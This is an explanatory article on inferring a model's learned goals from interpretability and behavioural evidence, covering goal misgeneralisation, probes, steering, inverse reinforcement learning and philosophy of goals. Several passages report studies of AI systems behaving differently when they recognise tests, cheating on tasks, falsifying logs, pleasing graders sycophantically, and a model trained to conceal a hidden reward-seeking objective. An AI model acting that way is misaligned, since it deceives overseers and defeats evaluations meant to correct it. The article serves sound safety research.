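# Inferring a model's high-level goals from interpretability evidence

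## What it means to infer a goal from a model's internals

Inferring a goal from a model's internals means using evidence from inside a neural network, as well as its behaviour, to work out which outcome the network selects its actions to reach. This is part of interpretability, the field of machine learning that tries to explain a network's computations in terms people can understand. Researchers look inside the network because the same behaviour often fits several goals, and those goals can lead to very different actions in a new situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no agreed method exists yet.

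The usual example of behavior that fits more than one goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained a network to guide a simulated mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. In every training maze, the cheese was in the top-right corner. "It goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the top-right corner" therefore both predicted every successful run. More mazes of the same kind would not show which description was right, because the cheese would always be in that corner. When the cheese was later put in random places, the mouse went to the corner.

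The goal of a related network is harder to describe. It was trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested it on about 5,000 new mazes where the route forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to walk there. So neither "cheese" nor "corner" adequately describes what this network learned. A better description includes both and says that the network is more likely to choose the cheese when it is close to the fork.

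### Four things people call a goal

For the mouse, "goal" could mean the training objective, which is whatever the training procedure rewards. Here that was reaching the cheese, and anyone with the training code can look it up. "Goal" could also mean the learned goal, which is the outcome that the trained network selects its actions to reach. Nobody writes a learned goal down. Training favours any network that scores well on the training mazes, and a corner-seeking network scored as well on them as a cheese-seeking one.

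A language model can be given its task in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route went towards the key. The researchers guess that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt's instruction does not always override this association. They did not test that explanation, but the behaviour shows that a prompt does not reliably reveal everything that influences a model's choices.

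A language model can also state a goal when asked. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that companies use in training, and to conceal that it did so. One of the false claims they taught it was that these graders give higher scores to any recipe with chocolate. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. The researchers could tell that this was not the reason only because they had trained the real one into the model, and they then challenged other teams to find it in a blind audit.

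Of the four, the learned goal is the one worth inferring, because it governs what a system does in situations that its training and prompt did not cover. It is also the only one that people cannot read directly in a document or on a screen.

### How the problem came to light

The maze is based on a navigation task that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2019, with a location as the misleading cue, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Langosco and colleagues built it, along with several other games, and published the results in 2022. They called the failure goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained on a reward *R* misgeneralises in this sense if it earns little of *R* in a new environment because it continues to act competently while appearing to pursue some other reward *R′*. An agent that acts incompetently in the new environment has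 a capability failure instead.

To make "appearing to pursue" exact, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal the observer doesn't know, and the second is that it is a device following a fixed rule, with no goal. Misgeneralisation requires a low reward and a path that is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world where any open square could be the goal, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept returning to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so nobody can simply run it on a language model.

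Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and scores points only by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. This ruled out getting the coin as the agent's goal, but the goal could still have been either to reach the end wall or to move right. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

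The network had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the component that picks the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. An investigator who took them for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there. Internal evidence can mislead too, if it comes from a part of the system that does not choose the actions.

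In another of the games, the agent came to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. A subgoal is an outcome worth reaching only because it leads to another one. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were now useless.

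More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation, and the mouse kept using location as a cue until the region that held the cheese was quite large. In each case, though, the designers already knew which two goals they had to distinguish, which is often not true with a language model.

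### The vocabulary of looking inside

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The maze network has about 3.5 million parameters, nearly all of them weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with every maze. There are 32,768 of them roughly halfway through the network. Most language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-OSS-20B, this list is 2,880 numbers long.

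Single numbers in such a list rarely match a concept a person would recognise. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns across many activations that correspond to a concept. Anthropic's researchers, who liken features to "virtual neurons", find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

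A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a very simple one to detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, subtracted, and averaged:

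$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

Here *a(x)* is the activation for prompt *x*, and *v* is a direction that points from "test" towards "real use". A new prompt's score is how far its activation lies along *v*. For each of six models, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a random real prompt scores higher than a random test prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At some other layers, the probe did worse than guessing.

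A result like this shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a tool can recover it from the activations, but not that the model uses it. One way to investigate that is steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and watches what changes. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations along the same direction towards "test", the models' answers mentioned testing more often, scoring 0.2 to 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3. In the maze, Mini and colleagues edited activations directly, setting one of the 32,768 to a high value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding spot as though the cheese were there. They could not send it everywhere, but a change in behaviour after an edit is much stronger evidence about what drives a choice than a successful probe.

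All of these techniques require white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights or activations. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and read outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. Outside testers have often had little more than black-box access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they commonly received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research asks for the same access that employees have.

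### When good behaviour is weak evidence

A model's behaviour in tests can mislead when the tests do not separate the candidate goals, as with the cheese and the corner. Formal results also limit what any observer can conclude from behaviour alone. Test behaviour can also mislead when the model acts differently on inputs that look like tests. A model that answers honestly throughout an evaluation could then have either the goal "be honest" or the goal "do what evaluations reward", and more evaluations of the same kind will not distinguish them.

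Current models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. It is less clear how much this recognition changes their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large one, improving its results if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

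The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that a task is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

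Reading the model's written reasoning does not remove the difficulty. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the company's o3 model from a late stage of its capability training to release. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, the share of runs with misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which.

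People want to look inside a model to answer questions like this, but what they find can still leave a lot open. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score reports based on interpretability tools. In 43% of audit transcripts, the scores linked an internal recognition of being tested to a concrete choice. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says almost nothing about whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

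To infer a goal, an investigator therefore has to work in order, starting with a goal claim, which is a claim that the system selects its actions because they lead to a named outcome. It must be precise enough to predict what the system would do in new situations. The investigator then uses behavioural tests to rule out as many rival claims as possible. If some remain, the investigator decides how much internal evidence the goal claim needs, decodes the candidate goals from the model's activations, and alters the decoded representations to see whether the model's choices change with them. The whole method also has to work on models whose hidden goal is already known.

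## Stating a goal claim that can be wrong

Philosophers disagree about what would make a goal claim true, which affects what evidence could show that it is false. Suppose that a mouse controlled by a neural network goes to the top-right corner of every maze, but nobody who searches the network can find anything that represents the corner. Reaching the corner could still be the mouse's goal on some accounts of goals, but not on others.

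### What a goal claim asserts

*Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the circuits and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance works from the program, assuming it runs as written. The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either method, so their opponents took the intentional stance. They assumed that the computer wanted to win and knew where the pieces were, then worked out its most rational move. People predict a mouse's behavior the same way when it can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

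At that point, Dennett claimed only that the stance is useful. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that a system really has a belief if the belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour. Applied to goals, this means a mouse has the goal of reaching the corner if that description predicts its movements better than any other.

An obvious objection is that this would count too many things as having goals. A lectern behaves just as it would if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believed that it was already there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put and picked a belief and a desire to match, so they gave us no new predictions. The same can easily happen with a neural network, because anyone can invent a goal that fits what it has already done.

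On belief-desire accounts, a goal is an internal state that combines with the agent's beliefs to cause its actions, so a desire can fit an action without being the reason for it. For example, a commuter who wants to save money might take the cheap train only because the car has broken down. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that researchers who look for goals inside a network are closer to this view than to Dennett's, even though many AI researchers cite Dennett.

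Philosophers also disagree about which states count as desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most common theories define them by dispositions to act. In one version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. If the definition left out belief, a person who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. The version with belief still has counterexamples, such as a nervous tennis player who starts to serve a certain way because he believes it will cause a double fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and that the tennis player's belief doesn't have this function.

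The choice of theory can change which goal we attribute to a network. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with whatever drives an organism's reward-based learning. His theory would seem to favour the coin as the CoinRun agent's goal, but the trained agent ran past the coin, so that goal is the wrong one to use for predicting what the agent will do next.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants interpretability researchers to recover a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Researchers need to identify whole propositions as well as active concepts, because a model whose activations contain the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system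 that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers doubts that probes can easily produce the goal entries in such a log. Training a probe for "there is a black tile on this square" requires many examples with known answers, which a board game supplies, but there is no similar source of right answers for "the model wants this". He does not think the log requires a mind, though. He uses "goal" broadly enough that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, so a goal claim need not imply that a system is conscious.

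Externalists hold that the content of a state depends partly on the world around the system. Chalmers illustrates this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its oceans is a different chemical. People there mean something different by "water", even if the same things happen in their heads as in ours. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) extends externalism to AI. It describes a bank customer, Lucie, who is denied a mortgage because a neural network gives her a score of 550. Even after the bank shows her every calculation, she cannot see what makes 550 a measure of creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's causal history. The mouse's causal history is ambiguous because it fits the cheese and the corner equally well as the goal.

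### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well someone's formal model of an agent fits the system, and a different model could give a different result.

Their first argument is about granularity. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, the protein in the cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now, or want to claim it now and eat it later. If a list of *n* statements describes a goal, someone can always add another statement and ask whether the longer list describes it better. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide this, and they think definitions precise enough to do so would be impractical outside toy examples.

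They also argue from multiple realisability, the possibility that different mechanisms do the same job. Two networks could both seek cheese but share no recognisable internal structure, and a single network could contain several mechanisms that each seek it. A detector trained to recognise cheese-seeking in one network might therefore fail on another.

Finally, a goal may not be wholly inside the agent. A mouse searching for cheese might register only that it is looking for something yellow. The agent may not even represent the goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of real mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, in which the mice's brain activity tracked their progress through a task. On their reading, the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it.

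### Reading a task from raw weights

Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument from multiple realisability with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Each task was to separate points drawn from two Gaussian distributions, whose means and variances differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could always separate the points, so every network was certain to learn its task. The researchers then tested whether another classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance.

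They infer that networks do not encode goals directly and that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart by examining a network's internals. They acknowledge that the classifiers might have been unsuited to the task, but doubt it because both kinds failed in the same way.

There is a good reason to suspect the classifiers anyway. Consider a tiny network with one input, *x*, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron multiplies *x* by 2 and the second multiplies it by 5. The output is 3 times the first result plus 1 times the second, which comes to 11*x*. Written in order, the weights are 2, 5, 3, 1. If the neurons swap places, the list becomes 5, 2, 1, 3, but the output is still 11*x*. Because this network is linear, the weights 1, 1, 5, 6 also give 11*x*, as do infinitely many others. For larger linear networks with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the same fact is

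$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)$$

for any invertible matrix $M$. A classifier that reads the weights position by position receives very different lists for networks that do exactly the same thing. If the networks in the experiment had hidden layers, multiplying their weight matrices together first would have removed this difficulty.

The problem is well known in weight-space learning, where researchers train models to predict a network's properties from its weights. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes the reordering of neurons as a key challenge for the field, and *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) notes that standard classifiers applied to raw weights do not explicitly account for it. In the experiments in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), methods that respected the symmetry consistently beat methods that did not. Another solution is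 to feed inputs to the network and study its responses. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) does this with hidden activations, using a method whose result does not depend on the order of the neurons.

Researchers have also worked for years on a question much like the experiment's. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) credits Eilertsen, Unterthiner and their colleagues with some of the first systematic attempts to predict from a network's weights which dataset it was trained on. The experiment's chance-level result is therefore more likely due to the choice of classifier than to a general fact about networks.

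The tasks are a more basic problem, because a network that sorts points into two groups does not choose actions to bring anything about. "Goal" here therefore means little more than "training dataset", and the experiment has no counterpart to the mouse that learned to seek the corner when its designers were rewarding it for cheese. The experiment also tests whether one classifier can recognise a task across hundreds of separately trained networks. Someone investigating a language model usually has one network, can record its activations on thousands of inputs, and does not need other models to represent the same goal in the same way. The experiment gives a reason not to expect a goal to be stored in the same weights in every network, but it is weak evidence that goals cannot be found in activations.

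### Replies to the arguments

The arguments do not depend on the experiment, but many of the questions that Rajcic and Søgaard ask about cheese could be tested experimentally. For example, swapping the piece of cheese could test whether the mouse wants that particular piece or any piece. Nobody needs to decide between two descriptions of a goal if they lead to the same choices in every situation that anyone cares about. Someone who runs a warehouse where a robot fetches cheese needs to know whether the robot seeks cheese or the corner where the cheese usually is, but doesn't need to know whether it would prefer one kind of cheese to another.

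Sometimes there may be no fact about which more specific goal a model has. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and hears the waiter ask how many. The customer wanted beans, but no particular number. Dennett also describes a thermostat so simple that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank, which makes it hard to insist that its states are about heat. As engineers give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, fewer other interpretations fit. By this reasoning, a maze network may support only broad goal claims, while a language model with many more connections to the world could support more specific ones.

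Multiple realisability is compatible with having a goal. In another of Dennett's examples, Martians can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The argument does count against a universal goal detector, and against assuming that the first mechanism found is the only one.

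For goals that depend on the environment, Chalmers suggests either including facts about the environment in the interpretation or describing the content in terms close to what the system can detect. For example, "the clear liquid around here" can usually replace "water". "The yellow thing" might work for the mouse, and a yellow block of wax would test that description.

Dennett rejected the view that belief is "in the eye of the beholder" long before Rajcic and Søgaard used the phrase in their paper's title. He argued that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether its predictions succeed is "perfectly objective". Two interpretations might predict equally well, and that would also be an objective fact. In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests, because Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating goal measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers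 make their assumptions explicit and use the measures only in appropriate settings. An investigator can meet much of that demand by stating the grain and the settings in the claim.

### A template for goal claims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of a network's inner workings should be causal and falsifiable. To hold a goal claim to that standard, an investigator can write down five things before running any tests.

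The investigator first specifies the outcome that the system is claimed to pursue, at a chosen level of detail. The system must be able to affect this outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves, so its movements cannot reveal whether it wanted to. The investigator then lists the contexts in which the claim should hold and the rival explanations that fit the evidence so far, including habits that involve no goal. Next, the investigator finds situations in which the rivals lead to different choices and predicts what the system will do in them. Finally, the investigator states what result would refute the claim.

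| | Maze agent | Chat model suspected of pleasing its grader |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Being in the top-right corner | Getting a high score from whatever grades the answer |
| Contexts | New mazes like those in training, with the cheese anywhere | Tasks whose prompt says how the answer will be graded |
| Rivals | Reaching the cheese; a habit of moving up and right | Giving users what they ask for; a habit of writing in the style that training rewarded |
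| Predicted choices | Takes the corner branch when the paths to cheese and corner fork; goes down or left when the only route to the corner starts that way | Follows the grader's stated taste when it conflicts with the user's request; switches when the stated taste is reversed |
| Refuting result | Takes the cheese branch at more than 10% of forks, or gets stuck when the route starts down or left | Reversing the grader's taste changes the answers no more than reversing the taste of a bystander who will never see them |

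The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but choosing it in advance prevents the investigator from changing it later. Mini and colleagues' network reached the cheese in 71% of forked mazes, which by that standard would refute both the corner claim and the claim that the network simply seeks cheese. Their better description combines the two claims, but it came from studying the network's choices. To avoid the lectern problem, it has to predict choices in mazes that weren't used to produce it.

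People who think of goals as internal causes would add another way for the corner claim to fail. If an investigator found and altered the network's representation of the corner, and the mouse still went to the same place, that representation would not be driving the choice. A second mechanism could still produce the choice, so this result would not rule out the goal itself.

A good test also needs a control. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model grids with two equally short routes to the goal square, one of which passed a useless key, along with matching grids that had no key. If the model's only goal was to reach the goal square, the key should have made no difference. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and its routes often differed from those in the matching grids. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since the model's choices varied between runs on the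 same grid.

For the chat model, habit is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in a version of Claude that is active when the model is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters people and tells them what they want to hear. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so the feature might indicate a character trait rather than a goal. Similarly, a model that puts chocolate in every recipe might only have learned a habit. If it stops when told that the grader hates chocolate, a fixed habit no longer explains its behavior.

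The test includes a bystander because a model might follow any preference that appears in its prompt. The conflict with the user's request helps distinguish a model that wants to please its grader from one that is trying to help the user. Either could respond to being told what a test is for, as the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did, because a model trying to help could take the description as a hint about what the user wants. Following the grader is harder to explain as helpfulness if the user has explicitly asked for something else.

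Even a carefully written goal claim predicts choices only if the investigator knows what the system believes. The chat model might want a high score but not believe what the prompt says about the grader, in which case a result that seemed to refute the claim would be misleading. But someone could also save any failed goal claim by inventing a false belief to explain the failure. Dennett noted in 1971 that people have to attribute beliefs and desires together, since each affects what the other predicts.

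Internal evidence can help here by providing a separate check on the model's beliefs. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to decode GPT-OSS-20B's map of its grid, then judged its moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but was wrong about where things were. With only four possible moves, though, some mistakes will look like good moves on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, perhaps because the researchers reduced an imprecise map to a single location for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several likely locations for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

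## What behaviour alone can settle

The standard way to work out a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives each outcome a number, and training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gets a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward that the agent's choices maximise. For the mouse that learned to seek the corner, this would be a reward for reaching the corner, even though the designers had rewarded it for reaching cheese. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

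### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for an agent that receives a reward for arriving in each state, such as a square of a maze. Let $R$ be the list of those rewards. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other state when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the same table when it follows its policy. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

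$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards, so the condition means that the agent could never do better by switching to another action. But if the mouse cared about nothing, so that $R$ was zero everywhere, the left-hand side would be zero too, and the condition would hold for every policy, including going to the corner every time.

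Other ambiguities matter less. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

A reward can also change in a way that looks much more important. Suppose that it depends on both the state $s$ that the agent leaves and the state $s'$ that it enters, and let $\Phi$ be any function that gives a number to each state. The shaping transformation is

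$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the agent adds up its discounted rewards along a path, each $\Phi$ term cancels with the next one, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so the best policy stays the same. For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let $\Phi$ be 10 in the left half of a maze and 0 elsewhere. The mouse now gets 9 extra points for entering the left half, loses 1 for each further step inside it, and loses 10 for leaving. These extra points always add up to zero when discounted back to the moment of entry, so the mouse behaves just as it did before. Someone who read this list of rewards might wrongly conclude that the mouse wants to enter the left half and avoid leaving.

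This is harmless for predicting choices, because $R$ and $R'$ favour the same choices in every maze as long as the discount factor stays the same. If it changes, the terms no longer cancel. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices partly random.

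### Wanting the wrong thing or planning badly

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses the best actions for its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a policy $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$ applied to a reward $R$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and errors. Any reward is then compatible with any policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever the reward is.

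The goal could even be the exact opposite of what it seems. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the negative of that reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A mouse that always reaches the cheese may want the cheese and plan well, or it may want to avoid the cheese and always pick the worst possible way of doing so. Watching it in more mazes won't show which is true, since both descriptions predict the same moves in all of them.

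Choosing the simplest description doesn't reliably pick out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit the policy are enough to generate it, so no such pair can have a much shorter program than the policy does. Silly pairs, such as a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it, come close to that minimum. Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only a few more instructions, so simplicity doesn't rule out the opposite pair either.

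Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is much longer than the silly ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong that effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why. They call this part of their argument a conjecture. They conclude that when people agree about each other's goals, they rely on shared assumptions they did not learn from behaviour.

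For a neural network, we can draw some of these assumptions from how it was trained. Training that rewards a mouse for reaching cheese has no obvious way to produce a mouse that hates cheese but always chooses the actions that worst serve its goals. Smaller planning errors are harder to rule out. A mouse that takes the branch leading to the corner might want to reach the corner, or it might want the cheese and misjudge the route.

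### What an experimenter can recover

If the agent does plan optimally, an observer who can design its environments can learn a great deal about its goals. Amin and Singh describe an agent that takes the shortest path to a square *x* from anywhere in a maze. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. More observations in the same maze would never distinguish these explanations, but moving the walls does. In one new maze the agent goes to *y*, which shows that it values *y*. In another, it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which shows roughly how much it values *y*.

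An experimenter with complete control of the environment can do this systematically. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. A single environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the agent's favourite state, and the same procedure finds its least favourite. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjusting $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. In a maze with 100 squares, seven experiments would find the best square, seven more would find the worst, and another seven would measure all the others to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio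 of the number of states to the permitted error.

Real experimenters have less power. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any square still averaged more than 5 for the best method they tried. They suggest choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan.

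The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally, which excludes the backwards planner. Its reward must stay the same in every environment and depend only on the state it reaches, which excludes shaping. The experimenter must see what the agent would do in every state. Even then, nobody can identify an agent with zero reward, because it may happen to act like an agent with any other reward.

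Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. One obstacle is that a language model's state includes all the text in its context, so nobody could list the possible states, let alone control how each leads to the next.

### Predicting choices somewhere new

An agent's choices also depend on what it believes, so even an observer who knows its goal may not be able to predict them. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behaviour reveals about an agent that picks whatever is best according to its internal model of the world. They assume the agent has correctly learned the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.

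Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works and how the results correlate with patients' blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything in the AI's experience. Under one, A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, while under the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose.

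The past behaviour still provides some information. Before seeing any of it, an observer knows only that the AI's estimate of A's success rate minus B's is between −1 and 1. Seeing it narrows the range to between −0.4 and 0.8. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range further, sometimes enough to rule out a choice. But if the AI learns that something about its patients has changed without learning how, the range goes back to −1 to 1, whatever the AI did before.

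These calculations assume that the observer knows the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the doctors' measure. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the doctors' measure are also healthy by the AI's, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how the two measures are related, the observer can infer nothing from past behaviour about what the AI will do in the new environment.

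Investigators are usually unsure about both a language model's goals and its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares this with watching a dog near unattended food. The dog's owner knows that it wants the food, so the owner can infer from its actions where it believes the food is. An observer who knew neither the dog's goals nor its beliefs could explain the same actions in many ways.

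### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure an AI system's goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, had already proposed a measure based on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict what it does. For a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each outcome, they imagine a family of agents that pursue $U$ with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. A parameter $\beta$ sets the skill, from 0 for random choices to infinity for perfect ones. The score compares the family member that best predicts the real agent with a guess that treats every action as equally likely:

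$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the imagined agent takes the action that the real agent took at step $t$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions available. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and entropy is a measure of randomness.

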